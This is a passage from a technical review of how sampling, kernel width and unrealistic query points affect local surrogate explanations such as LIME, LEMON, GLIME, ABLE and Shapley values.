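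The paper did not measure how well the surrogates matched the models, though it acknowledged that the number of rows could affect the accuracy of the local predictions. If the regression weights all the rows in a cluster equally, every patient assigned to that cluster gets the same coefficients, so with two clusters, a whole hospital gets only two explanations. The survey *Explainable AI for clinical risk prediction* (2023) describes the results of such methods as average explanations that help people understand a system's general behaviour.

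*Deterministic Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations for Stable Explainability* (2021), a longer version of the work, tested explanation quality on 12 datasets by measuring the cosine similarity between each explanation's coefficients and those of a logistic regression trained on all the features. The similarity is 1 when the two lists of coefficients are proportional and 0 when they are unrelated. DLIME or a variant with a tree-based surrogate matched or beat LIME on almost every dataset. LIME was significantly better on one artificial dataset, and a variant that used k-means clustering instead was best on a second.

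This comparison favours DLIME in two ways. First, the logistic regression has one set of coefficients for the whole dataset, so an explanation that barely changes between patients can score well. Second, LIME ran with its default settings, which bin the features. As the previous section showed, a binned coefficient can be negative for half the instances even when the model's slope is positive everywhere. For a linear model with symmetric features, the average cosine similarity would be about zero even with well-chosen query points.

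### Letting the model's outputs choose the rows

Clustering by feature values ignores the model, so two applicants with similar values can be grouped together even if they fall on opposite sides of a threshold the model uses. *Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations* (Plumb, Molitor and Talwalkar, 2018) had already proposed a method, MAPLE, that addresses this problem. MAPLE trains a random forest on the black-box model's outputs and weights each training row by how often it falls in the same leaf (final group) of a tree as the instance being explained. If a row shares a leaf with the instance in 60 of 100 trees, and each of those leaves holds ten rows, its weight is 0.6/10 = 0.06.

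The resulting neighbourhood is narrow along features where the output changes quickly and wide along features that don't matter. The trees split where the output jumps, so for an instance near a jump, nearly all the weight goes to rows on its side. A linear fit to those rows may then give a coefficient of zero to the feature that causes the jump. Plumb and colleagues suggest detecting this by plotting the feature's values among the weighted rows and checking whether the instance's value is near the middle.

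"Model Agnostic Supervised Local Explanations" tests MAPLE and LIME on eight datasets by adding noise to test instances and comparing each surrogate's prediction with the model's output. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1 on standardised features, MAPLE had the smaller error on seven datasets. LIME had the smaller error on the eighth, but the difference was not statistically significant. For house prices, the error was 0.21 for MAPLE and 0.37 for LIME.

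With a noise standard deviation of 0.25, MAPLE was significantly better on four datasets, but LIME was significantly better on the three with the most features (70, 103 and 103). Noise adds up across features, so at this noise level the average test point is about 2.5 units from the instance with 103 features, compared with 0.7 with eight. Plumb and colleagues consider the larger distance too far to count as local.

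Björklund and colleagues' method, SLISE, requires the surrogate to match the model exactly at the instance and then tries to fit as many real rows as possible within an error tolerance ε. Leaving out the penalties on the coefficients, it minimises

Σ (r²/n − ε²)

over the rows whose error r is no larger than ε. Each such row lowers the sum, and all other rows count for nothing. The selected rows need not be close to the instance, as long as one linear formula works for all of them.

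SLISE's surrogates predicted the model's output to within 0.1 for a larger share of other rows than those of LIME or SHAP, another popular explanation method that creates artificial inputs. This is partly because SLISE is designed to maximise the number of rows it fits. Using real rows does not guarantee repeatable results, however. SLISE was less consistent between runs on the car data and on images of handwritten digits, which had few rows for their number of features.

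The choice of rows can also change what the explanation compares the input with. When Björklund and colleagues explained why a network classified a digit as a 2, the explanation based on all digits highlighted the line at the bottom and the empty space in the middle. When they kept only images of 2s and 3s, the highlighting shifted towards the centre and right side, where those two digits differ. Similarly, a bank could compare an applicant with everyone in its records or only with people under 30.

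Amoukou and Brunel (2026) cluster rows by how much each feature matters to the prediction. For every row, they measure the increase in prediction error when they train a model without a given feature. They then report the average increase for each feature across the instance's cluster. This requires observed outcomes and an extra model for each feature, and it gives importance scores rather than slopes.

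### Too few rows near the instance

All these methods depend on how many rows resemble the instance, and that number falls quickly as features are added. In a dataset of 1,000 rows with two independent, normally distributed features, about 466 rows are within one standard deviation of an instance that is average in both. With ten such features, about 22 rows are that close in every feature, barely enough to estimate ten slopes and an intercept. With 20 features, the expected number is 0.5. If the features are correlated, more rows are nearby because the data fill less of the space.

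Unusual instances have even fewer neighbours. Choosing a fixed number of nearest rows, such as the 50 in one of DLIME's variants, ensures enough rows for a fit, but the neighbourhood widens where data are scarce. With 1,000 rows and one normal feature, the 50 rows nearest to the average lie within 0.06 standard deviations of it. For an instance 2.5 standard deviations above average, the 50 nearest rows are up to 0.86 standard deviations away. Their mean is about 2.1 standard deviations above average, so the surrogate describes less extreme cases than the one it is supposed to explain.

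Artificial points drawn to match the training data are also scarce where those data are sparse. When Gruber drew points from density estimates of the Boston housing data, the coefficients varied more between runs for an extreme outlier than for the average house. But an analyst can always draw more artificial points.

### Adding noise or swapping values

An analyst can generate any number of query points by altering observed rows. The analyst picks a row at random, adds a small random number to each feature, queries the model and repeats. If the added numbers are normally distributed, this is the same as drawing from a kernel density estimate of the features' joint distribution, so the query points partly preserve the correlations between features.

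How much of the correlation the points keep depends on the size of the noise. If two features have a variance of 1 and a correlation of ρ, independent noise with standard deviation τ reduces the correlation to ρ/(1 + τ²). The table shows the effect on an unweighted surrogate for the earlier example f = x₁ + (x₁ − x₂)³, with a correlation of 0.9. In the third column, a point is off-data if x₁ − x₂ is more than three standard deviations from its average in the real data.

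| Noise τ | Correlation | Off-data points | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.3% | (1.6, −0.6) |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.4% | (1.7, −0.7) |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 3% | (2.1, −1.1) |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 11% | (3.1, −2.1) |
| 1 | 0.45 | 37% | (7.6, −6.6) |
| Marginal sampling | 0 | 34% | (7, −6) |

Adding noise as large as the features' own spread gives steeper coefficients than marginal sampling, even though half the correlation remains. The noise widens each feature's spread as well as weakening their correlation, so the differences between x₁ and x₂ are larger than under independent draws. Checking only that the features are still correlated in the query points would not reveal this.

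In the temperature example, adding independent noise lowers the coefficient of the nurse's rating, 2/(2.1 + τ²), from 0.95 without noise to 0.85 at τ = 0.5 and 0.65 at τ = 1. Noise also helps with near-duplicate features, such as income before tax and income after tax. Varying the two separately lets the analyst see which one the model uses, but only by testing combinations that hardly ever occur in the records.

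Adding noise with the same correlations as the data keeps the sampled points closer to real rows. In the cubic example, correlated noise with τ = 1 gives coefficients of (2.2, −1.2) instead of (7.6, −6.6). Matching the correlations works when relationships are roughly straight lines. Temperature and the nurse's rating are closely related but uncorrelated, so matching their correlation would not keep noisy points on the curve. Learned generators of realistic points, which a later section covers, are designed to follow such curves.

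Adding numbers to feature values doesn't work for categories, and it can give an applicant 2.3 loans. Swapping values between rows avoids both problems because every value comes from a real record, but it weakens the correlations between features. If each feature of a randomly chosen row has a probability p of being replaced by another row's value, a correlation of ρ between two features falls to (1 − p)²ρ. At p = 0.5, a correlation of 0.8 becomes 0.2. ModelOriented's localModel package draws each swapped value separately, so the correlations in the data are lost. It can combine values from real records into a 19-year-old with 30 years in the same job.

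## Does weighting nearby points make any sampling scheme local?

A proximity kernel gives nearby query points more influence. A narrow kernel makes the choice of sampling scheme unimportant if queries are unlimited and the densities are smooth, but the choice often still matters with a few thousand queries. LIME's default kernel is too wide to change much, and a narrow kernel can leave almost no query points with any weight.

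### Form, centre and width

A sampling distribution has a form (such as normal or uniform), a centre and a width. The model f(x) = x³ shows how each affects the surrogate. Suppose the effective distribution is symmetric with mean m and variance v, and write x = m + u. The covariance of x³ with x is then 3m²v + E[u⁴], and dividing by v gives the coefficient

b = 3m² + κv, with κ = E[u⁴]/v²

Here m represents the distribution's centre, v its width and κ its shape, with κ equal to 3 for a normal distribution and 1.8 for a uniform one. If the instance is at x = 2, two standard deviations above the data's mean of zero, the model's slope there is 12.

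| Centre | Standard deviation | Coefficient, normal | Coefficient, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the data | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Instance | 1 | 15 | 13.8 |
| Instance | 0.5 | 12.75 | 12.45 |

Here the centre of the sampling distribution matters far more than its form. LIME's `sample_around_instance` option changes only the centre, and the samples keep the standard deviation of the training data.

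A kernel changes both the centre and the width of the effective sampling distribution. If the draws are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a kernel of width ν gives an effective mean of 2/(1 + ν²) and an effective variance of ν²/(1 + ν²). At ν = 0.5, the coefficient rises from 3 to 8.3. With ten features, LIME's default width is 2.37, which gives an effective mean of only 0.30, an effective standard deviation of 0.92 and a coefficient of 2.8. This is slightly further from 12 than the unweighted coefficient, because narrowing the distribution lowers the coefficient by 0.45 while shifting the centre raises it by only 0.27.

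Kopper varied LIME's kernel width when explaining a random forest whose output rises and falls with one feature. At a width of 0.08, LIME's line had a slope of −4.5, which matched the forest's predictions near the instance. At a width of 2, the average slope was positive, at 0.64.

A kernel can also be too narrow. In another of Kopper's simulations, with three features, the outcome rose with a slope of 5 up to a threshold and was flat beyond it. LIME recovered the local slope only at kernel widths between about 0.1 and 0.7. Wider kernels averaged the two slopes, and narrower ones gave coefficients that varied widely over 100 repetitions. Kopper suggests using the smallest width that still gives stable coefficients.

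### How many query points does the kernel leave?

As the number of queries grows, the coefficients from sampling widely and then weighting converge to those from sampling the effective distribution directly. With limited queries, though, wide sampling can waste most of them on points with almost no weight.

The effective sample fraction measures this waste. Suppose the model's outputs scatter around the surrogate with variance s², and the query points have weights πᵢ. A weighted average of the outputs then has a variance of s² Σπᵢ² / (Σπᵢ)², compared with s²/n for n equally weighted points. In a large sample, n weighted points are therefore worth nφ equally weighted ones, where

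φ = (E[π])² / E[π²]

In the first loan example, the weights of the seven points sum to 4.33 and the squared weights sum to 3.45, so the seven points are equivalent to 4.33²/3.45 = 5.4 equally weighted points.

A fraction near 1 means the weights are nearly equal, so the kernel has hardly changed the sampling distribution. A fraction near 0 means a few points determine the fit.

To calculate the fraction for LIME, we need the exact kernel, and published formulas differ. The copy of LIME's code on Hugging Face takes the square root of exp(−D²/width²). With the default width, this gives

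π = exp(−D² / (2ν²)), with ν = 0.75√d

Many papers leave out the square root, which makes the kernel narrower than it is in the package.

Take d independent standard normal features, an instance at the average of each, and no bins. The kernel is a product of one factor per feature, so φ is too. For one feature,

E[π] = 1/√(1 + 1/ν²) and E[π²] = 1/√(1 + 2/ν²)

and therefore

φ = [ √(1 + 2/ν²) / (1 + 1/ν²) ]^d

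With ten features, ν² = 0.5625 × 10 = 5.625. The bracketed term is 1.1643/1.1778 = 0.9885, and its tenth power is 0.89. The kernel therefore keeps the equivalent of 89% of the query points, so it hardly localises the fit. If the code didn't take the square root, the figure would be 70%.

φ is lower for an instance away from the average. If the instance's squared standardised values add up to 10, which is typical for ten features, φ is 73%. The surrogate is still not local, because the effective mean is only 15% of the way from the data's average to the instance. In the default version with four equally likely bins per feature, φ is 98%.

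Now take uniform draws between −3 and 3 and a kernel width of 0.5, with the instance in the middle. The limits are six kernel widths away, so the integrals can run over the whole line with practically no error. For one feature,

E[π] = ν√(2π)/6 = 0.209 and E[π²] = ν√π/6 = 0.148

where the π under the square roots is the number 3.14. The fraction for one feature is 0.209²/0.148 = 0.295. For two features it is 8.7%, and for ten it is 0.295¹⁰, or about 5 in a million. An analyst would need about 20 million queries to get the equivalent of 100 equally weighted points.

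The table compares both calculations with other combinations for ten features and an instance at the average.

| Draws | Kernel width | Effective standard deviation per feature | Effective fraction | Worth of 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread of the data | 2.37 (default) | 0.92 | 89% | 4,460 |
| Normal, spread of the data | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.6% | 30 |
| Uniform on [−3, 3] | 2.37 (default) | 1.55 | 62% | 3,100 |
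| Uniform on [−3, 3] | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.0005% | less than one |
| Normal around the instance, standard deviation 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 100% | 5,000 |

Only the last scheme is both local and efficient. No intermediate kernel width fully solves the problem for wide sampling. With normal draws from the data's distribution, a width of 0.80 gives an effective sample size of a tenth of the number of query points, but reduces the effective standard deviation only to 0.63.

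Very small weights also let the ridge penalty shrink the coefficients to nearly zero, as happened earlier on the coarse grid. The expected total weight of 5,000 uniform draws is about 0.0008 at a width of 0.5.

RapidMiner's *Local Interpretation (LIME)* describes a tool that samples uniformly. The tool draws random values between the minimum and maximum of each feature, queries the model, and then weights the same points separately for each instance. As with observed rows, one set of queries can serve any number of explanations, which local sampling does not allow.

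A default kernel can also be too wide. DIANNA's wrapper around LIME uses a default kernel width of 25 for tabular data, according to *Source code for lime_tabular*. With ten binned features, even the most distant query point has a weight of 0.99, so all points count almost equally. LIME itself defaults to 25 for text, where it measures distance differently.

### Sampling at the decision boundary

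In 2018, Laugel and colleagues were the first to show clearly that weighting may not be enough. In the half-moons example described earlier, the random forest had an AUC of 0.93. AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one class above a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But LIME's linear boundaries did not follow the forest's boundary near each instance.

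To measure this, they drew points uniformly from a ball around the instance and computed the AUC of the surrogate's outputs against the forest's predicted classes. They expressed the ball's radius as a share of the largest distance from the instance to any point in the dataset. For three instances from the half-moons dataset, LIME's local fidelity was clearly worse in small balls than in large ones.

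Their own method, LocalSurrogate, moves the centre of the sampling distribution:

1. It generates points in a growing ball around the instance until it finds one that the model puts in the other class.
2. It draws query points uniformly from a ball around this boundary point.
3. It fits the surrogate to the model's classes at those points.

They compared it with LIME at its default kernel width and at a width they tuned for each dataset. For the four real datasets, they used forests of 200 trees.

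| Dataset | LIME, default kernel | LIME, tuned kernel | LocalSurrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-moons | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Breast cancer | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Credit card default | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Online news | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| Tennis matches | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

The radius was 5% on the real datasets. For half-moons the paper gives it once as 20% and once as 5%.

Tuning the kernel closed almost the whole gap on half-moons, which has two features, but helped little on the real datasets, which have more. This is probably because the effective sample fraction of a narrow kernel becomes too small with many features, so a tuned kernel has to stay fairly wide. For example, with 20 normally distributed features, a kernel width of 0.5 and an average instance, 5,000 queries are equivalent to less than one equally weighted point.

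The AUC is defined only if the ball contains both classes. Laugel and colleagues acknowledge that a radius too small to reach the boundary causes problems. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well a surrogate follows changes in probability around an instance far from any boundary.

Sokol and colleagues object that the comparison used LIME with binning switched off. They consider the two methods incomparable for this reason, because binning is part of how LIME makes an explanation local. Without binning, only the kernel and the sampled points can make the explanation local.

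The objection is a fair defence of the packaged LIME, which the experiment did not test, but binning would probably not have improved the scores. A binned surrogate gives the same output everywhere within a bin, so if a small ball lies inside a single bin for every feature, the surrogate cannot rank the points in it and its AUC is 0.5. The packaged version also draws its query points from the whole range of the data and, as calculated above, weights them almost equally. Its locality comes from what its coefficients compare, not from where the points lie.

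### LEMON: drawing from the kernel

LEMON, a sampling method from 2023, keeps the points around the instance but draws them from the kernel itself, so no weighting is necessary. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, describe the procedure and test it on five datasets. It first picks a random direction by drawing a standard normal number for each feature and dividing the result by its length. It then draws a distance r from the distribution

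F(r) = ∫₀ʳ K(s) s^(d−1) ds / ∫₀ᴿ K(s) s^(d−1) ds

where K is the kernel, d is the number of features and R is the largest distance allowed. The factor s^(d−1) is there because a shell of larger radius has more room for points. With a flat kernel in ten dimensions, half of the points lie in the outermost 7% of the radius. For a Gaussian kernel, LEMON sets R so that 99.9% of the distribution lies within it. With ten features and a width of 0.5, R is 2.7 and half of the points are more than 1.5 from the instance.

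Sampling each feature from a narrow distribution still produces points some distance from the instance being explained when there are many features. LEMON also doesn't account for correlations in the training data.

Shrestha and colleagues explained three kinds of model at six kernel widths. On average, LEMON's root-mean-square error was 47% lower than LIME's. For a random forest on the 13-feature Wine data, LEMON reduced the error from 0.041 to 0.018 at a width of 0.1 and from 0.545 to 0.120 at a width of 4.

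The results at both ends of this range need careful interpretation. The test points came from the same distribution that LEMON uses to fit its surrogate, and such measures favour sampling schemes that resemble them, as a later section discusses. At a width of 4, about 45% of the test values for each feature are more than three standard deviations from the instance. LIME's large error there comes mostly from extending its surrogate far beyond the data, which few users would want to do.

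At a width of 0.1, LIME has almost no query points near the instance except the instance itself. With 13 normal features, the effective fraction is about one in 120 billion. The surrogate is therefore almost constant and equal to the model's output at the instance. The error is small because the forest's output changes little over such a short distance, but the coefficients contain almost no information. Low error alone therefore does not show that an explanation is useful.

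Shrestha and colleagues then kept LEMON's sampling but replaced the linear surrogate with one made of connected straight pieces, which reduced the error by another 32%. Much of the error left under LEMON's sampling therefore came from the surrogate's linear form, which no choice of query points can correct.

### GLIME: moving the weights into the draws

Tan and colleagues offer several samplers under the name GLIME. GLIME-Binomial draws directly from LIME's effective distribution for images, so it converges to the same coefficients as LIME as the number of samples grows. GLIME-Gauss adds normal noise to the instance and uses no kernel, which makes it almost the same as LEMON with a Gaussian kernel. It also does not use a reference, the grey or black patch that LIME puts in place of a missing part of the image. Versions with uniform or Laplace noise work the same way.

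The tests used 100 ImageNet photographs and two image classifiers. GLIME's surrogates reproduced a larger share of the variation in the model's output (R²) than LIME's did. At kernel widths of 0.25 and 0.5, LIME's R² was close to zero. For one photograph at a width of 0.25, with 16,384 samples, R² was 0.00 for LIME, 0.99 for GLIME-Binomial and 0.56 for GLIME-Gauss.

The figure of 0.99 is weak evidence of a useful explanation, because at this width the effective distribution almost never removes a patch. With 20 patches, about 96% of runs with 16,384 samples drawn from it would contain only copies of the original photograph. A surrogate can reproduce that one constant output perfectly without showing which patches matter.

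The comparison also depends on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues use the number of missing patches as the squared distance. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, this gives an effective fraction of about one in a million. The Python package uses cosine distance for images by default. With that distance, an image with half its patches missing still has a weight of 0.50, and the effective fraction is 89%. The default image explainer therefore localises too little, as the tabular one does.

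Ten people rated explanations of correct classifications from 1 to 5, giving GLIME an average of 3.37 and LIME 2.96. For incorrect classifications, the ratings were for whether the explanation helped reveal the reason for the error, and GLIME averaged 3.42 and LIME 2.33. The samples are small, but the second difference is large.

Tan and colleagues also found that a surrogate fitted to samples perturbed by noise with standard deviation σ matches the model best in a ball with a radius larger than σ. This is because, with d features, a typical sample lies about σ√d from the instance. A σ of roughly r/√d is therefore a reasonable starting point for explaining a neighbourhood of radius r.

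### ABLE: bracketing the boundary

Khadka, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ABLE*, return to the decision boundary and place points on both sides of it. Their method uses adversarial attacks, which are searches for the smallest change to an input that makes the model change its class:

1. It generates 150 neighbours by adding random noise to the instance. The noise has a maximum length of 0.2, with features in units of their standard deviations.
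2. It attacks each neighbour until the model changes its class.
3. It attacks the resulting point until the class changes back.
4. It fits a logistic regression to the 300 points from steps 2 and 3.

The two points in each pair lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides of it, so the surrogate gets equal numbers of points from both classes however far the instance is from the boundary. The noise only varies where the attacks start, and the method uses no kernel.

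Because the two classes lie so close together, the size of the coefficients does not show how quickly the model's probability changes. If a straight line separates the points perfectly, a logistic regression without a penalty can keep improving its fit by making every coefficient larger. The ratios between the coefficients still give the direction of the boundary.

The experiments covered six tabular datasets and three kinds of neural network, with 100 instances per dataset. ABLE's best version had an average R² of 0.906, compared with 0.502 for both LIME and GLIME. Some version of ABLE had the highest R² in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset and network. The widest gap was for a simple network on the Covertype data, where ABLE scored 0.972 and LIME 0.026. Both exceptions were for TabNet, a network designed for tables. In one of them, on the Adult income data, LIME scored 0.946 and the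 best version of ABLE scored 0.874.

These averages are not directly comparable, because Khadka and colleagues scored ABLE on points within 0.2 of the instance and each other method on points from its own sampling procedure. LIME therefore had to match the network across much of the data, which is harder for a linear formula.

Three of ABLE's four versions also need the model's gradients, so they do not treat the model as a black box. The fourth, which uses only queries, had an average R² of 0.831 and took two to four seconds per explanation, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 seconds for LIME. The paper compares ABLE's 300 queries with LIME's 5,000, but the 300 are the points used in the final fit and do not include the work of finding them.

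### Around the instance or around the boundary?

Laugel and colleagues argue that a surrogate for a classifier should approximate the boundary that matters for the prediction, and that query points around the instance may all belong to one class. Khadka and colleagues agree. LEMON and GLIME are instead designed to reproduce the model's outputs around the instance. Sokol and colleagues list these as competing aims that need separate measures, along with a third, matching the model over its whole input space.

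A loan example shows how much the answers can differ. Suppose a bank approves applications that its model gives a probability of at least 0.50. Our applicant earns 50,000, owes 20,000 and gets a probability of 0.60. Each extra 10,000 of debt lowers the probability by 0.05. Income has no effect above 40,000, but each 10,000 below that level lowers the probability by 0.30.

With query points close to the applicant, the coefficient is zero for income and −0.05 per 10,000 for debt. If a difference of 10,000 in income counts as the same distance as a difference of 10,000 in debt, the nearest point on the boundary has an income of about 37,000 and a debt of about 22,200. With query points close to that boundary point, the coefficient for income is 0.30 and the coefficient for debt is still −0.05, so income looks six times as influential as debt.

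The first explanation describes how a small change in income or debt would affect the probability, which is what an applicant who expects a modest pay cut needs to know. An applicant who wants to know how they could lose the approval needs the second, which describes what separates this application from the nearest rejection. Neither explanation can replace the other, although they would agree if the model were linear between the applicant and the boundary.

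The argument that query points must include both classes is strongest when the model returns only a class, because every output around a confident prediction is then the same. If the model returns a probability, points from a single class can still show how it varies. But a random forest's probability may be constant near the instance, and the coefficients will then be zero unless the sampling distribution is wider or has a different centre.

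Moving to the boundary also has drawbacks. A model that predicts a quantity such as a house price has no boundary unless the user chooses a threshold. An applicant far from the boundary and one close to it can share a nearest boundary point and so get the same explanation.

The nearest boundary point also depends on how the analyst scales the features. If 20,000 of debt counts as the same distance as 10,000 of income, the nearest boundary point in the loan example moves to an income of 50,000 and a debt of 40,000. Income has no effect there, so its coefficient drops from 0.30 to zero, although the bank's model and the applicant have not changed.

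## Do unrealistic query points spoil an explanation?

Uniform, grid and marginal sampling combine values of different features regardless of whether those values occur together. Suppose the heights in a medical dataset average 1.70 metres with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and the weights average 70 kilograms with a standard deviation of 15, with a correlation of 0.5 between them. A height of 1.90 metres and a weight of 40 kilograms are each two standard deviations from average, so neither is remarkable on its own. If both features follow bell curves, only about one real patient in 300,000 is at least that tall and at most that heavy. When height and weight are drawn independently, the rate rises to about one in 1,900, so 5,000 query points would include two or three such combinations.

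Training only reduces the model's error on observed rows, and no row is close to a 1.90-metre patient weighing 40 kilograms. The model's output for such a patient is an extrapolation, which depends on how this kind of model behaves outside its training data.

### How models behave without data

In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) examined how models behave in regions without training data. They trained random forests on 200 rows with two features, x₁ and x₂, which had a correlation of 0.9. The outcome was x₁ plus a little noise, so x₂ had no effect on it. Near the training rows, the forests' predictions changed mainly with x₁, as they should, but in the corners of the feature space that had no rows, they changed with both features.

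This happens because every leaf of a tree outputs the average outcome of its training rows, so the output of a leaf that covers an empty corner comes from rows outside that corner. One tree may split on height and group our patient with tall people, who are mostly heavy, while another may split on weight and group the patient with light people, who are mostly short. The forest averages the two outputs, although the patient resembles neither group. Neural networks have a different problem in the empty corners, where the outputs of 100 networks trained on such data varied much more than they did among the rows.

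Hooker and Mentch tested permutation importance, which shuffles one column and measures how much worse the predictions get. It queries off-data points for the same reason marginal sampling does. In a model that includes sex, they note, shuffling pregnancy status produces as many pregnant men as pregnant women. Their simulated outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus noise. Five features had a coefficient of 1, and two of these had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance ranked the correlated pair above the other three for forests and neural networks, and often above a feature with a coefficient of 1.2. It ranked the features correctly for a linear regression. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. With more training rows, the distortion disappeared at low correlations and shrank at high ones.

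In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same case and propose three replacements that reduce or eliminate extrapolation. Hooker and Mentch suggest drawing the shuffled feature conditional on the others, or retraining the model without it. Retraining shows whether a feature is needed to predict the outcome, which is little help to a rejected loan applicant who wants to know about the model the bank already has.

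Hooker and Mentch exempt LIME from their criticism because they regard it as staying close to the data. This is true when LIME makes small changes around an instance, but not when the LIME package samples tabular data with its default settings.

### Why break the correlations at all?

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend the use of unrealistic inputs. They distinguish a property of a person from the number that someone enters into a program. Biology links a person's height and weight, but anyone can change the height entered into the program without changing the weight. The effect on the output is a fact about the program, and finding it requires no theory of how height affects weight.

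Their example has two binary features that are always equal in the data, and a model that outputs x₁. The real rows are all (0, 0) or (1, 1), so they cannot show whether the model uses x₁ or x₂. Only the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which never occur in the data, can show which one it uses.

The example can be extended to show what each side is worried about. Let the model output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1), and write r for its output at (1, 0) and s for its output at (0, 1). A linear surrogate fitted to all four combinations with equal weights has the coefficients

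b₁ = (1 + r − s)/2 and b₂ = (1 + s − r)/2

| Model | r | s | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only x₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses only x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Averages the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Extrapolates steeply | 3 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

All four models give identical outputs on every real row, so fitting a surrogate to those rows alone determines only that b₁ and b₂ add up to 1. An auditor who needs to know whether a bank's model uses x₂ therefore has to query off-data points. But in the last model, the coefficient of −1 for x₂ comes entirely from an output that no real applicant will get.

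The two papers disagree partly because Hooker and Mentch judge an importance score against the process that generated the data, while Janzing and colleagues judge it against the model. When a forest uses x₂ in the empty corners, giving x₂ credit is therefore wrong by the first standard but correct by the second. Even by the second standard, the credit may reflect behaviour that affects nobody, so an explanation that relies on off-data points can mislead readers about how the model behaves on real data.

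### The same choice in Shapley values

The dispute is best known from Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. If the features of an instance become known one at a time, the model's expected output changes at each step, and the newly known feature gets credit for that change. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

Computing the expected output requires values for the absent features. If only the height of 1.90 metres is known, the analyst can draw weights from people of that height, which gives conditional Shapley values, or from everyone, which gives marginal (also called interventional) Shapley values.

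*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and defined it with conditional draws. It then approximated these by assuming that the features are independent, which amounts to using marginal draws. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should have been defined with marginal draws in the first place. They wrote partly to stop others from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

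A small calculation shows the difference. Let f = x₁, and let both features be normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. Under conditional draws, learning x₂ first moves the expected output from 0 to ρx₂, because x₂ is informative about x₁. Learning x₂ second changes nothing. The average of the two orders gives

φ₁ = x₁ − ρx₂/2 and φ₂ = ρx₂/2

For an instance with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the conditional values are 0.55 and 0.45, and the marginal values are 1 and 0. The unused feature, x₂, gets nearly half the credit under the conditional method and none under the marginal method.

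The word "marginal" has two meanings here. In LIME's marginal sampling, the analyst draws every feature separately. In marginal Shapley values, the absent features come from their joint distribution, for instance from one randomly chosen record. If only an applicant's income is known, the debt and the monthly payment come from the same record, so they fit each other but need not fit the income. Such a query breaks fewer relationships than a typical LIME draw, but it can still be an off-data point, as *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) points out. That paper splits the Shapley value into parts to combine its marginal and conditional versions.

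*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also shows conditional values giving credit to an unused feature, in an example where the two features usually match. Its title describes a compromise in which inputs are changed independently, but only where there are data. This works if the correlated features sometimes differ, but when they always match, the only points left are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and nothing can separate their effects.

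The reason for a correlation can also matter. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) fills in the absent features according to how the known ones would affect them in the real world. If two features are correlated because of a common cause, setting one does not change the other, and the result equals the marginal values. If each feature influences the other, the result equals the conditional values. This approach requires knowing the causal structure. Janzing and colleagues deliberately avoid that requirement by considering only the inputs to the program.

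### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They recommend marginal values for finding out how a particular model works, and conditional values for using a model to learn about the world. If the features are independent, the two are the same.

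They argue for being true to the model using a logistic regression that predicts defaults on LendingClub loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value, set up to ten of them to their averages one after another, and recorded the fall in the predicted log-odds of default. Following the marginal ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster. This result was almost guaranteed, because in a logistic regression a feature's marginal Shapley value is exactly the change in log-odds from setting that feature to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature without changing the others.

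As their example of being true to the data, Chen and colleagues took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a lasso model, which tends to keep only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit over the group, so ranking genes by them recovered more of the 40. A researcher choosing genes for further experiments would want this. But they got a similar benefit from marginal values by training an elastic net, which itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional values took six hours.

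Conditional values can also assign importance to a feature that the model does not take as input. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model of five-year mortality on survey data from 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional values still assigned it importance because it is correlated with waist circumference and other inputs. Chen and colleagues suggest using conditional values to check whether a model indirectly depends on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

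The distinction is useful, but we can learn little about extrapolation from the experiments, because all the models are linear or logistic. Hooker and Mentch proved that breaking correlations does not harm permutation importance for a linear model, since its slope is the same everywhere. Janzing and colleagues also tested only linear models. They defined the correct credit for a feature as its coefficient times its distance from average. This is the marginal Shapley value, so their comparison favoured the marginal version from the start. With a flexible model, a user can want an explanation that is true to the model and still not care what the model predicts for a patient who is 1.90 metres tall and weighs 40 kilograms.

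### Broken sentences and grey patches

For text and images, LIME switches parts of the input on and off at random. With text, the result is often not a sentence. *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". A classifier trained on ordinary reviews may still recognise the second version as negative. Deletion is a bigger problem when the model judges grammar. In "The cats sleeps on the sofa", deleting words mostly leaves the error in place or adds another, so the output hardly changes. Replacing "sleeps" with "sleep" would show which word matters.

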